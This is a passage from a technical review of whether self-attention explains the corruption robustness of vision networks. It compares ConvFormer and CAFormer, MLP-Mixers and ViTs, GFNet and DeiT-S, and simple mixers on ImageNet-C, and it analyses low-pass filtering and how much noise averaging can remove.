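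*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey of how transformers fail, repeats the warning that early comparisons were unfair but still attributes Paul and Chen's results largely to the "shape bias of self-attention", a tendency to recognize objects by outline more than by texture. Pinto and colleagues' figures fit that explanation poorly. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, ViT-B/16 identified the shape 30.8% of the time, ConvNeXt-B 30.6% and Swin-B 27.0%. Only ViT-L/16 scored much higher, at 47.2%, and it uses the same kind of attention as ViT-B/16.

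## Replacing convolution with attention in the same backbone

The ConvFormer and CAFormer families (Yu et al., 2022) are more alike than DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which differ in nearly every part. The two families differ mainly in the last two of their four stages, where CAFormer uses self-attention instead of 7 × 7 depthwise convolution. They share the channel MLPs, the kind of classifier and the convolutional layers that shrink the grid of tokens.

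Replacing convolution with attention changes 12 of the 18 blocks in the smallest size (S18) and 21 of the 36 blocks in the three larger sizes (S36, M36 and B36). The comparison therefore measures what attention adds late in a network, after convolutions have processed the image. When the models were trained on standard ImageNet and tested on 224-pixel images, CAFormer had the lower normalized mCE at every size.

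| Size | ConvFormer clean accuracy | CAFormer clean accuracy | ConvFormer mCE | CAFormer mCE | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S18 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 51.7 | 47.4 | 4.3 |
| S36 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 47.1 | 44.7 | 2.4 |
| M36 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 46.5 | 42.6 | 3.9 |
| B36 | 84.8 | 85.5 | 46.3 | 42.6 | 3.7 |

Yu and colleagues also pretrained both families on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, and fine-tuned versions of all the networks on 384-pixel images. CAFormer had the lower mCE in all 16 comparisons, by these margins:

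| Training data and resolution | S18 | S36 | M36 | B36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 224 pixels | 4.3 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 384 pixels | 4.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet-21K first, 224 pixels | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet-21K first, 384 pixels | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The 384-pixel networks started from weights trained at 224 pixels, so the 16 comparisons come from only eight separately trained pairs.

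### Equal clean accuracy

CAFormer is also 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate on clean images at each size, so part of its lead on corrupted images may reflect better recognition in general. However, ConvFormer-M36 and CAFormer-S36 both classify 84.5% of clean images correctly, so clean accuracy can't explain why CAFormer-S36 has an mCE 1.8 points lower (44.7 compared with 46.5).

The same pair helps to split up the gaps in the first table. At size S36,

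$$47.1 - 44.7 = \underbrace{(47.1 - 46.5)}_{0.6} + \underbrace{(46.5 - 44.7)}_{1.8}.$$

Widening ConvFormer from S36 to M36 brings its clean accuracy level with CAFormer-S36 and closes 0.6 of the 2.4 points. At size M36,

$$46.5 - 42.6 = \underbrace{(46.5 - 44.7)}_{1.8} + \underbrace{(44.7 - 42.6)}_{2.1}.$$

Here, narrowing CAFormer to S36 lowers its clean accuracy to ConvFormer's and cuts its 3.9-point lead by 2.1 points. So, depending on model size, between a quarter and slightly over half of CAFormer's lead is associated with better clean accuracy.

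Comparing ConvFormer-M36 with CAFormer-S36 controls for clean accuracy, training images, number of epochs and depth, since both networks have 36 blocks. It doesn't control for width. ConvFormer-M36 is wider, with 57 million parameters against 39 million, and needs 60% more computation. The extra width probably favours ConvFormer, because widening never raised mCE in either family at this resolution. The comparison also doesn't control for differences in the optimizer or in the inner workings of the mixer.

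Two other pairs have matching clean accuracy, both at 384 pixels. ConvFormer-B36 and CAFormer-S36 both reach 85.7%, with mCEs of 48.1 and 42.7 respectively. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, ConvFormer-M36 and CAFormer-S36 both reach 86.9%, with mCEs of 39.0 and 36.8. No pretrained pair matches at 224 pixels, but linear interpolation between neighbouring ConvFormer sizes gives an estimate. At CAFormer-M36's clean accuracy of 86.6%, ConvFormer's estimated mCE is about 36.5, compared with CAFormer's 35.2. The same method gives gaps of 1.2 points for S18 and 1.0 for S36.

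At the standard resolution, attention lowers normalized mCE by roughly one to two points at equal clean accuracy. A 1.8-point reduction is about 1.4 points on the raw scale, or about half the three-point gap between ResNet-101 and DeiT-S. The backbones are too different to subtract one number from the other, but the comparison suggests that attention could account for a substantial part of that gap, though not all of it.

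Matching clean accuracy may remove part of attention's benefit. If attention helps a network recognize objects in general, it also causes the better clean accuracy, and someone choosing between the two designs would care about the full difference of 2.4 to 4.3 points. The smaller difference left after matching is the relevant one for the claim that attention gives special protection against corruption.

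Replacing convolution with attention had a larger effect on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult natural photographs, where it raised accuracy by 7.7 to 8.4 points. CAFormer-S36 still leads ConvFormer-M36 there by 3.3 points, although the two have equal clean accuracy. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that redesigned convolutional networks caught up with DeiT-S on ImageNet-C but stayed well behind it on ImageNet-A.

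### What else changed with the mixer

Yu and colleagues trained ConvFormer with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.004 and CAFormer with LAMB at 0.008. LAMB is similar to AdamW but is designed for large batches and scales each layer's update to the size of that layer's weights. The choice of optimizer can have a large effect on corruption error. When Bai and colleagues switched ResNet-50 from SGD to AdamW, its raw error rose by 2.4 points, or about 3 on the normalized scale. I expect a smaller effect here because AdamW is much more similar to LAMB than to SGD, but these results are not enough to measure it.

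 A ConvFormer trained with LAMB would settle the matter.

The regularization also differs slightly. On standard ImageNet, the three larger CAFormers used dropout of 0.4 to 0.5 in the classifier, and the ConvFormers used none. The smallest pair differed in stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, both settings were identical at size M36 but not at every other size. The pretrained M36 pair is therefore the best controlled of the set, and CAFormer still led by 3.2 points at 224 pixels.

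Yu and colleagues report one result per network and no repeated runs. In Wang and colleagues' repeated runs, the standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.6 points of raw error, or roughly 0.3 to 0.8 normalized. If Yu and colleagues' networks vary by a similar amount, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 1.1 points, so a gap of 1.8 in one pair could partly be chance. The overall pattern is much harder to attribute to chance, because if the two designs were equally robust, CAFormer would lead in all eight separately trained pairs only once in 256 times.

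The pointwise layers inside the convolutional mixer double the number of channels before the depthwise convolution and halve it again afterwards. For $C$ channels, the two mixers have these numbers of weights:

$$\text{convolution: } 2C^2 + 49 \cdot 2C + 2C^2 = 4C^2 + 98C, \qquad \text{attention: } 4C^2.$$

With 320 channels, the convolution mixer has 440,960 parameters and the attention mixer has 409,600. The pointwise layers in the convolution mixer keep the two networks nearly equal in size. In an earlier experiment by Yu and colleagues (2021), the networks differed more in size. A small network with plain depthwise convolution throughout had 11.9 million parameters and 78.1% clean accuracy, while one with pooling followed by attention in the last two stages had 16.5 million and 81.0%. The clean gaps between ConvFormer and CAFormer are much smaller, which suggests that the extra parameters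 accounted for a good part of that 2.9-point difference.

The extra nonlinearity in ConvFormer's mixer complicates the comparison. Wang and colleagues lowered corruption error partly by removing activation and normalization layers, so part of any robustness gain in CAFormer may be unrelated to attention.

### Reach and resolution

Unlike a 7 × 7 convolution, self-attention uses weights that depend on the image, and it reaches every token. For 224-pixel images, the third stage has a grid of 14 × 14 tokens, and one convolution covers at most 49 of the 196. Each block extends the reach by three tokens in every direction, so five blocks are enough to cross the grid, and the third stage has at least nine. ConvFormer can therefore combine distant parts of the image, but less directly than CAFormer.

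At 384 pixels the same grid has 24 × 24 tokens, and a convolution covers under 9% of them. If reach matters, attention's lead should grow with resolution, and it did. Between 224 and 384 pixels, CAFormer-M36's mCE fell from 42.6 to 41.7, while ConvFormer-M36's rose from 46.5 to 48.4. Part of the growth therefore came from ConvFormer getting worse on corrupted images, even though its clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6%.

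The larger gaps at 384 pixels may also partly reflect how each design handles enlarged corruptions. The published ImageNet-C images are 224 pixels wide, and enlarging them coarsens the noise and widens the blur. d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2021) kept their ImageNet-C tests in *Transformed CNNs* at 224 pixels to avoid this distortion. The 224-pixel results are therefore safer to rely on.

A convolution with global reach would help to separate the effect of reach from that of image-dependent weights. *HyenaPixel* (Spravil, Houben and Behnke, 2024) presents one for the same kind of backbone, with kernels almost twice as wide as the grid. Its CHpxFormer-S18 model uses ordinary 7 × 7 convolutions in the first two stages and global ones in the last two, where CAFormer uses attention. Its clean accuracy is 83.0%, the same as ConvFormer-S18's and below CAFormer-S18's 83.6%, so global reach alone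 did not improve accuracy on clean images.

The test is partly confounded because the global mixer also multiplies features by one another, so its output depends on the image in a way that an ordinary convolution's doesn't. Another version treats the tokens as a single sequence and reaches 83.5% without attention. Testing these networks on ImageNet-C would show whether the same holds for corruption error.

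### Compared with larger networks and more data

For comparison with the swap's effect, the table uses results from Yu and colleagues (2022) to show how much mCE falls when each network is enlarged by one model size or pretrained on ImageNet-21K, all at 224 pixels.

| Change | ConvFormer | CAFormer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S18 to S36 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| S36 to M36 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| M36 to B36 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
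| Pretraining, S18 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Pretraining, S36 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Pretraining, M36 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| Pretraining, B36 | 11.3 | 10.8 |

In a small network, replacing convolution with attention lowers mCE about as much as moving up one size or pretraining on more data. In larger networks, attention lowers it more than increasing the size does. For example, CAFormer-S36, with 39 million parameters, has a lower mCE than ConvFormer-B36, with 100 million (44.7 against 46.3). But at the largest size, pretraining lowers mCE about three times as much as attention does.

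Two networks that both use attention can also differ far more in mCE than ConvFormer-S18 and CAFormer-S18 do. Swin-T and CAFormer-S18 have similar numbers of parameters, but their mCE in the same table is 62.0 and 47.4. ConvFormer-S18, which has no attention, is at 51.7. Swin-T and CAFormer-S18 differ in their form of attention, backbone and training, and together these differences change mCE over three times as much as replacing convolution with attention in the last two stages.

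### Turning a trained convolution into attention

d'Ascoli and colleagues made the swap inside networks that had already finished training. They converted the 3 × 3 convolutions in the last stage of ResNet-RS, an improved family of ResNets, into attention layers with nine heads, one for each position in the kernel. Each head has the weights

$$A_{ij} = (1 - g)\,\text{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j) + g\,\text{softmax}_j(p_{ij}),$$

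where $p_{ij}$ depends only on the relative position of the two tokens and $g$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. When $g$ is near 1 and the second term has a sharp peak, the head picks out one neighbour, as one entry of a convolution kernel does. As $g$ falls, the weights depend more on the image.

After 50 epochs of fine-tuning, ResNet50-RS's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 36.8% to 48.0%, and five larger networks gained 4.6 to 8.8 points. In the network that d'Ascoli and colleagues examined most closely, the first layer converted to self-attention stayed close to a convolution, while most heads in the later layers came to rely on image content.

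Attention probably accounts for only part of these gains, because the fine-tuning also introduced DeiT's augmentation, a new optimizer and larger training images. As a control, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks without attention, but only for clean accuracy. ResNet50-RS improved from 78.8% to 80.4% without attention and to 81.0% with it, so attention contributed 0.6 of the 2.2 points. Augmentation alone could explain several points on ImageNet-C, since adding RandAug and Mixup cut ResNet-50's raw error by 4.6 points in Bai and colleagues' experiments. ResNet50-RS also started unusually low. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 46.1% in the same table, only 1.9 points below the converted network.

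### Other swaps

Several groups have compared mixers in a common backbone without measuring corruption error. *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) put five mixers into one architecture and found that their ranking depends on the block around them. In a transformer-style block, a form of global attention reached 83.2% clean accuracy and depthwise convolution 83.1%. In ConvNeXt's block, attention fell to 78.6%, while convolution reached 83.2%. *UniNeXt* (2023) likewise found that a different common architecture narrowed the gaps between mixers and changed their order. If differences in corruption error also depend on the surrounding architecture, CAFormer's lead of a few points may not carry over to other backbones.

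Hu and colleagues also tested shifted and rotated images. Under shifts, global attention gave the least consistent predictions and the two convolutional mixers gave the most consistent. An advantage under noise or blur therefore does not necessarily extend to other changes in the image.

*Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?* (Chen, 2024) argues for attention on theoretical grounds. It concludes that attention layers are smoother than convolutional ones, meaning that a small change in their input can change their output less. However, the analysis assumes random weights, and its extension to whole networks compares ViTs with ResNets, which differ in more than their use of attention or convolution.

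Newer work has mostly tested either convolution against attention on clean images or different kinds of attention on corrupted ones. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) replaces the attention in Swin and PVT, another transformer, with a new convolutional mixer. With identical training, it reports better clean accuracy. *LSNet* (2025) gives ImageNet-C results for whole networks, but compares mixers by clean accuracy. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) tests a mixer between convolution and attention in a small ViT. Such a mixer could help separate the effect of choosing which tokens to combine from the effect of weighting them.

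*Your Attention Matters* (2025) compares five kinds of attention in a ViT on corrupted images. Doubly stochastic attention, which also limits the total weight each token can receive, lost less accuracy than the usual softmax attention. Linear attention, an approximation that needs less compute, sometimes collapsed entirely when trained on corrupted data. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) tests a modified attention against a standard ViT-S on ImageNet-C. CAFormer uses only softmax attention, so its lead over ConvFormer may differ with another kind.

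## Pooling, MLP, random and identity mixers

ConvFormer and CAFormer both learn how to mix tokens, so comparing them does not show how much a block needs a learned mixer, or any mixer at all. On clean images, a block has surprisingly little need for either. Yu and colleagues (2022) trained three more networks that share one four-stage backbone and differ only in the mixer. IdentityFormer has no mixer, RandFormer uses random mixing in the last two stages only, and PoolFormerV2 uses pooling throughout.

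| Size | Parameters (millions) | IdentityFormer | RandFormer | PoolFormerV2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S12 | 12 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| S24 | 21 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 80.7 |
| S36 | 31 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 |
| M36 | 56 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 82.2 |
| M48 | 73 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 82.6 |

At the largest size, a network without any mixer is only 2.2 points less accurate than one with pooling. Other parts of the block matter far more. Yu and colleagues (2021) found that replacing pooling with the identity in the original PoolFormer-S12 lowered clean accuracy from 77.2% to 74.3%, while removing the channel MLP instead kept the network from converging and left it at 5.7%.

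These networks should do badly on ImageNet-C if attention is the main source of corruption robustness, but the 2022 robustness table omits all three. The original PoolFormer also seems to have no published ImageNet-C score. Most of the corruption evidence on simple mixers therefore comes from spatial MLPs and their relatives.

### How far IdentityFormer sees

Before the final average, IdentityFormer combines neighbouring positions almost only in its four downsampling convolutions. The first has a 7 × 7 kernel and moves in steps of 4 pixels, and the other three have 3 × 3 kernels and each double the step. One token in the last stage therefore covers a square with sides of

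$$7 + 2 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 8 + 2 \cdot 16 = 63 \text{ pixels},$$

or about 8% of a 224-pixel image. The classifier averages 49 of these local views. This makes IdentityFormer a good test of the idea that attention helps by letting a damaged region draw on distant parts of the image, because IdentityFormer can hardly do that at all.

IdentityFormer's clean accuracy depends heavily on its convolutions. Yu and colleagues (2022) also put identity mixers into the layout of DeiT-S, which has non-overlapping 16-pixel patches and a constant grid. This model reached 68.2% accuracy, against 79.8% for DeiT-S. Adding an overlapping convolutional stem raised its accuracy to 75.4%, recovering 7.2 of the 11.6 points lost. Wang and colleagues found that changes to the first layer can move clean and corrupted accuracy in opposite directions, so IdentityFormer's clean accuracy is a poor guide to its corruption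 error.

### MLP-Mixer on ImageNet-C

MLP-Mixer keeps the patches and channel MLPs of a ViT but replaces self-attention with a two-layer MLP across positions. ResMLP is similar but uses a single linear layer in place of the two-layer MLP.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) tested published networks on the 15 standard corruptions. Mixer-B/16, with 59 million parameters, had a normalized mCE of 67.4, against 76.7 for a ResNet-50. Their clean accuracies were nearly the same, at 76.5% for the Mixer and 76.1% for the ResNet. The training recipe could explain the whole nine-point advantage, because MLP-Mixer's usual training includes strong augmentation and a conventional ResNet-50's does not. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-50 trained with the DeiT recipe had a raw error of 50.3%, lower than Mixer-B/16's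 53.0%.

ViT-B/16 did much better than either, at 52.0, but it had ImageNet-21K pretraining and 81.4% clean accuracy. Benz and colleagues also had a ViT-B/16 trained only on standard ImageNet, with 76.7% clean accuracy, almost the same as Mixer-B/16's. They used it in their adversarial tests but left it out of the ImageNet-C table.

Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, found no advantage for MLP-Mixer over ResNet-50. Both networks had a plain error of 65.5%, averaged over severities 2 and 5, compared with 47.8% for DeiT-S. But their Mixer-B was only 72.5% accurate on clean images, four points below the figure in Benz and colleagues. Their ViT-B was also several points lower, while their DeiT networks matched the published accuracies. Image preprocessing that didn't suit the Mixer and ViT weights would explain this pattern, and Pinto and colleagues'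 experience with BiT shows that such a mistake can lower accuracy by many points.

The same experiments count against the view that shape bias explains corruption robustness. Morrison and colleagues measured nearly equal shape bias in Mixer-L (38.6%) and DeiT-S (38.3%), but Mixer-L's corruption error was 69.7% and DeiT-S's was 47.8%. The smallest Swin had less shape bias than ResNet-50 and still made far fewer errors under corruption.

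### The effect of the training recipe

*RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of 49 architectures, suggests how much the training recipe can change these comparisons. It trained every network for 100 epochs with ordinary crops, flips and colour changes. ResNet-50 scored 41.4, ViT-B/16 29.9 and Mixer-B/16 26.6. These scores are one minus mCE, which appears to be plain accuracy on corrupted images, since ResNet-50's score is close to the raw accuracy that Bai and colleagues measured.

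Adding AugMix, an augmentation designed for corruption robustness, raised Mixer-B/16 to 40.3 and ResNet-50 to 44.3. The Mixer gained 13.7 points, about four times its original gap to the ViT, and its gap to ResNet-50 shrank from 14.8 points to 4.0. *RobustART* concludes that convolutional networks are stronger than transformers and Mixers on natural corruptions under aligned training, but this training recipe is a poor one for transformers and Mixers. The benchmark also finds the reverse order under adversarial attacks, which is a good reason not to use the many adversarial results on MLP-Mixer as evidence about noise or blur.

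### MLP-Mixer and ViT with the same training

A closer comparison of attention with spatial MLPs comes from *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021). It covers ViTs, MLP-Mixers and ResNets trained from scratch on standard ImageNet, with the same basic image processing. Both the ViTs and the Mixers overfitted badly with their usual optimizer, so the experiments also used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which solves

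$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon).$$

At each step, SAM moves the weights $w$ a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$ fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. SAM raised accuracy on corrupted images from 33.8% to 48.8% for Mixer-B/16 and from 46.6% to 56.5% for ViT-B/16, but by only 2.2 points for ResNet-152.

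With SAM, the ViT leads at every matching size and patch width. The number after the slash in a model's name is the patch width in pixels. The corruption scores are averages over 19 corruptions, including the four extra ones.

| Networks, trained with SAM | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Gap under corruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S/16 and Mixer-S/16 | 78.1 and 72.9 | 53.0 and 42.0 | 11.0 |
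| ViT-B/32 and Mixer-B/32 | 73.6 and 72.4 | 50.7 and 46.2 | 4.5 |
| ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 | 79.9 and 77.4 | 56.5 and 48.8 | 7.7 |
| ViT-S/16 and Mixer-B/16 | 78.1 and 77.4 | 53.0 and 48.8 | 4.2 |
| ViT-S/14 and Mixer-B/8 | 78.8 and 79.0 | 54.2 and 48.9 | 5.3 |

The last two rows compare networks of different sizes so that their clean accuracies are similar. The attention models still lead by four to five points, although the Mixers have more than twice as many parameters. Mixer-B/16 is about level with the ResNets. Interpolating between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 at Mixer-B/16's clean accuracy gives 48.3%, compared with 48.8% for the Mixer itself. Access to the whole image was evidently not enough to make the Mixer as robust as a ViT.

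Part of the ViT's advantage over a spatial MLP may come from the limits that softmax puts on its attention weights, rather than from the weights' dependence on the image. A spatial MLP has a separate weight for every pair of positions, which gives it a lot of freedom to fit the training images. Without SAM, Mixer-B/16 had a lower training error than ViT-B/16 but was 8.2 points less accurate on clean test images. Removing the softmax from ViT-B/16's attention similarly reduced training loss from 0.65 to 0.56 and clean accuracy from 74.6% to 70.5%, even though the weights still depended on the image. There is no ImageNet-C score for the version without softmax.

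### A static mixer that matches DeiT-S

*Global Filter Networks for Image Classification* (2021) presents GFNet, whose mixer is global and static but much more constrained than a spatial MLP. It applies a Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ to the grid of tokens, multiplies each frequency by a learned number, and transforms back:

$$u = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(K \odot \mathcal{F}(x)\big).$$

For the four tokens used earlier, $x = (1, 1, 3, 1)$, the transform is $(6, -2, 2, -2)$. With the filter $K = (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5)$, the product is $(6, -1, 0.5, -1)$ and the output at the second token is 1.375. A convolution whose kernel covers the whole row and wraps around at the ends gives the same result. Its weights for the second token are about (0.19, 0.56, 0.19, 0.06). GFNet learns one such kernel per channel and uses it at every position, so the weight between two tokens depends only on their offset,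 not on their positions or content.

The table lists GFNet alongside the spatial MLPs. The two Mixer rows come from Benz and colleagues, and the others come from *Global Filter Networks for Image Classification*.

| Network | Mixer | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Normalized mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 26 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Mixer-L/16 | spatial MLP | 208 | 71.8 | 75.8 |
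| Mixer-B/16 | spatial MLP | 59 | 76.5 | 67.4 |
| ResMLP-12 | spatial MLP | 15 | 76.6 | 66.0 |
| DeiT-S | self-attention | 22 | 79.8 | 54.6 |
| GFNet-S | global filter | 25 | 80.1 | 53.8 |

GFNet-S and DeiT-S are the most informative pair. They have similar size, computation and clean accuracy, both keep a constant grid of tokens, and GFNet's training follows most of the DeiT recipe. GFNet-S, the static network, has an error 0.8 points lower. That difference is too small to show that it is better, since Zhou and colleagues measured 56.2 for a ViT-S with the DeiT recipe, but the result is decent evidence that a network can match DeiT-S under corruption without image-dependent mixing.

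GFNet-S and DeiT-S differ in more than the token mixer. A global filter needs fewer parameters than attention, and GFNet-S uses the difference to add depth, with 19 blocks instead of 12. It is also trained without random erasing or repeated augmentation. DeiT-S is 4.6 points more accurate on ImageNet-A (18.9% against 14.3%), consistent with the earlier comparisons, in which attention helped more on difficult natural photographs than on ImageNet-C.

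*CycleMLP* (2021) reports a similar score, 53.7, for CycleMLP-S, an attention-free network that mixes tokens along short stretches of rows and columns. Its table probably mislabels Swin-T as Swin-S. It lists Swin-S at 62.0, more than eight points worse than CycleMLP-S, but Yu and colleagues' 2022 table gives that score to Swin-T and 52.7 to Swin-S. At 52.7, Swin-S is roughly equal to CycleMLP-S, which is about the same size. The comparison with DeiT-S is less impressive because DeiT-S is much smaller than CycleMLP-S.

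The per-corruption scores in *CycleMLP* suggest that mixers without attention don't share one characteristic weakness. ResMLP-12 is worse than DeiT-S on all 15 corruptions, by 4.6 points on zoom blur and 17.8 on fog. CycleMLP-S is three to four points better than DeiT-S on the three kinds of noise but about five points worse on glass blur, fog and elastic distortion.

### Separating reach from image-dependent weights

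Each of these mixers changes reach, image dependence or both.

| Reach | Static weights | Image-dependent weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local | pooling, depthwise convolution | window attention |
| Global | random mixing, spatial MLP, global filter | self-attention |

Pooling isolates the effect of local averaging because it has no learned weights. A spatial MLP is meant to isolate the effect of reach, but unlike a convolution, it also doesn't share weights across positions. *Global Filter Networks for Image Classification* separates these two effects on clean images. In a 12-block network with DeiT-S's width, static convolutions with 3 × 3 and 7 × 7 kernels had 77.7% and 78.2% accuracy, and the global filter had 78.6%. ResMLP, which has the same reach as the global filter but no shared weights, had 76.6%. Greater reach helped slightly when weights were shared, but comparing only ResMLP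 with the convolutions would have suggested that it hurt.

The original PoolFormer experiments allow a rough split of attention's benefit on clean images. Replacing pooling in the last two stages with a spatial layer raised accuracy from 77.2% to 77.9%, and using attention there raised it to 81.0%:

$$81.0 - 77.2 = \underbrace{(77.9 - 77.2)}_{\text{learned global mixing: } 0.7} + \underbrace{(81.0 - 77.9)}_{\text{attention: } 3.1}.$$

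The second term probably overestimates image dependence, because the attention version has about a third more parameters than the spatial one and also mixes channels, which the spatial layer doesn't.

The corruption results only partly separate the effects of reach and image dependence. Comparing GFNet with DeiT-S suggests that image dependence adds little once a mixer has global reach. Between MLP-Mixer and ViT, however, up to four or five points could come from image dependence, the softmax or less overfitting. No experiment discussed here tests reach alone on ImageNet-C, and there seems to be no controlled experiment that swaps all these mixers into the same model.

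Such an experiment would use one four-stage backbone and change only the last two stages, where global mixers are affordable. The candidates would be the identity, pooling, a 7 × 7 depthwise convolution, random mixing, a spatial MLP, a global filter, window attention and self-attention. Each would need the same channel processing around it, so that attention's extra matrices don't count as a benefit of mixing. The effect of image dependence would then have two estimates,

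$$E(\text{convolution}) - E(\text{window attention}) \quad \text{and} \quad E(\text{global filter}) - E(\text{self-attention}),$$

and a disagreement between them would mean that the value of image-dependent weights changes with reach.

All versions should be trained with the same optimizer, under both a weak and a strong recipe, because AugMix helped MLP-Mixer so much. With three seeds each and the run-to-run variation that Wang and colleagues found, the difference between two mixers would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 to 0.5 points of raw error. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the one between ConvFormer and CAFormer at equal clean accuracy. The results should list all 15 corruptions separately beside clean accuracy, because an average could hide opposite effects on noise and fog.

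A smaller test would be to run IdentityFormer, RandFormer and PoolFormerV2 on ImageNet-C. This needs no training, because Yu and colleagues have released their 2022 models. IdentityFormer-M48 and PoolFormerV2-S24 have nearly equal clean accuracy (80.4% and 80.7%), as do RandFormer-M48 and PoolFormerV2-S36 (81.4% and 81.6%). If IdentityFormer also matched PoolFormerV2 under corruption, it would be hard to argue that robustness depends much on passing information between distant tokens.

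## Low-pass filtering as an explanation, tested by smoothing CNNs

Self-attention, pooling and random mixing all replace a token with a weighted average of several tokens. Averaging reduces noise, so averaging, rather than image-dependent weights, could explain some of the robustness of transformers. Researchers can easily test this by adding averaging to a convolutional network (CNN) and measuring how much its corruption error falls.

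### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the rate at which a pattern repeats across an image or a grid of tokens. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as the overall shape of an object, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as edges, texture and most pixel noise. Frequency ranges from 0, for a constant value, to $\pi$, for a pattern that alternates at every position. A pattern of frequency $\omega$ repeats every $2\pi/\omega$ positions, so a pattern of frequency $0.3\pi$ repeats about every seven pixels.

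The four tokens used earlier, $x = (1, 1, 3, 1)$, split into a constant part of 1.5 and a remainder of (−0.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5), which holds all the higher frequencies. A low-pass filter weakens the higher frequencies more than the lower ones. For example, averaging each token with its neighbours using the weights (1, 2, 1)/4 multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $(1 + \cos\omega)/2$. This leaves a constant unchanged, halves a wave at $\pi/2$ and removes one at $\pi$. The kernel (−1, 2, −1) instead multiplies the wave by $2 - 2\cos\omega$, which is 0 for a constant and 4 at $\pi$. A convolution can therefore be a low-pass or a high-pass filter, depending on its learned weights.

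### Fourier measurements and noise tests

Park and Kim (2022) argued in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* that in trained networks, attention consistently acts as a low-pass filter and convolution as a high-pass filter. They ran test images through a ResNet-50, a small ViT, a small Swin, and PiT (a ViT whose grid shrinks in stages). After each layer, they took the Fourier transform of the features and subtracted the log amplitude at zero frequency from the log amplitude at the highest frequency. If this difference falls across a layer, the layer has weakened fine variation relative to the constant part.

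In the ViT, attention layers almost always lowered the difference, except in the early blocks, where they strengthened high frequencies. The ViT's channel MLPs and ResNet's convolutions raised the difference. PiT and Swin broadly followed the same pattern. Attention also tended to reduce the variance between positions, while convolutions and channel MLPs increased it. Park and Kim built a hybrid network, AlterNet, on the idea that attention and convolution complement each other.

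To connect this with robustness, they added noise from one narrow frequency band at a time:

$$x_{\text{noise}} = x_0 + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(\delta) \odot M_f\big).$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\delta$ is random noise, $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and the mask $M_f$ keeps a band 0.1$\pi$ wide. High-frequency noise hurt the ResNet much more than the ViT. The ViT was vulnerable to low-frequency noise instead, so the test doesn't show a general advantage for transformers.

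The ResNet's weakness also does not simply grow with frequency. In a similar test in *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (Park and Kim, 2021), a ResNet-50 was most vulnerable to noise around 0.3$\pi$ and fairly robust between 0.6$\pi$ and 0.8$\pi$. Park and Kim suggested that 3 × 3 convolutions average out noise that repeats about every three pixels but not longer patterns, so convolutions evidently do some useful smoothing too.

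These noise tests compare whole networks, so they have the same problem as the comparison between DeiT-S and ResNet-50. The Fourier measurements isolate individual layers, but at a much coarser scale than pixel noise. With 16-pixel patches, the finest pattern that a grid of tokens can hold repeats every 32 pixels. Pixel noise reaches the attention layers only as a disturbance to the contents of each token, after the patch layer has combined the pixels. Attention can still help by averaging these disturbances across tokens, but this isn't the same as filtering high frequencies out of the image.

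### How much noise averaging can remove

Suppose each token is a clean value $x_j$ plus noise $n_j$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and the mixer uses fixed weights $a_j$ that sum to one. The noise in the output is $\sum_j a_j n_j$, and its variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j a_j n_j\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_j a_j^2\, \mathbb{E}[n_j^2] + \sum_{j \neq k} a_j a_k\, \mathbb{E}[n_j n_k].$$

If the noise is independent from token to token, the last sum is zero and the variance is $s^2\sum_j a_j^2$. Equal weights minimize the variance. With $N$ tokens, they give $s^2/N$, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$.

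| Weights | $\sum_j a_j^2$ | Standard deviation left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal on 196 tokens | 0.0051 | 7.1%, a 14-fold cut |
| Random softmax on 196 tokens, as in RandFormer | about 0.0055 | 7.4% |
| Equal on 9 tokens, as in 3 × 3 pooling | 0.111 | 33% |
| Equal on 4 tokens, as in a 2 × 2 blur | 0.25 | 50% |
| Half on one token, the rest spread over 195 | 0.251 | 50% |

The benefit shrinks quickly when attention concentrates on a few tokens, as the last row shows. A head that puts half its weight on one token removes no more noise than a 2 × 2 blur, even though it can attend to the entire image.

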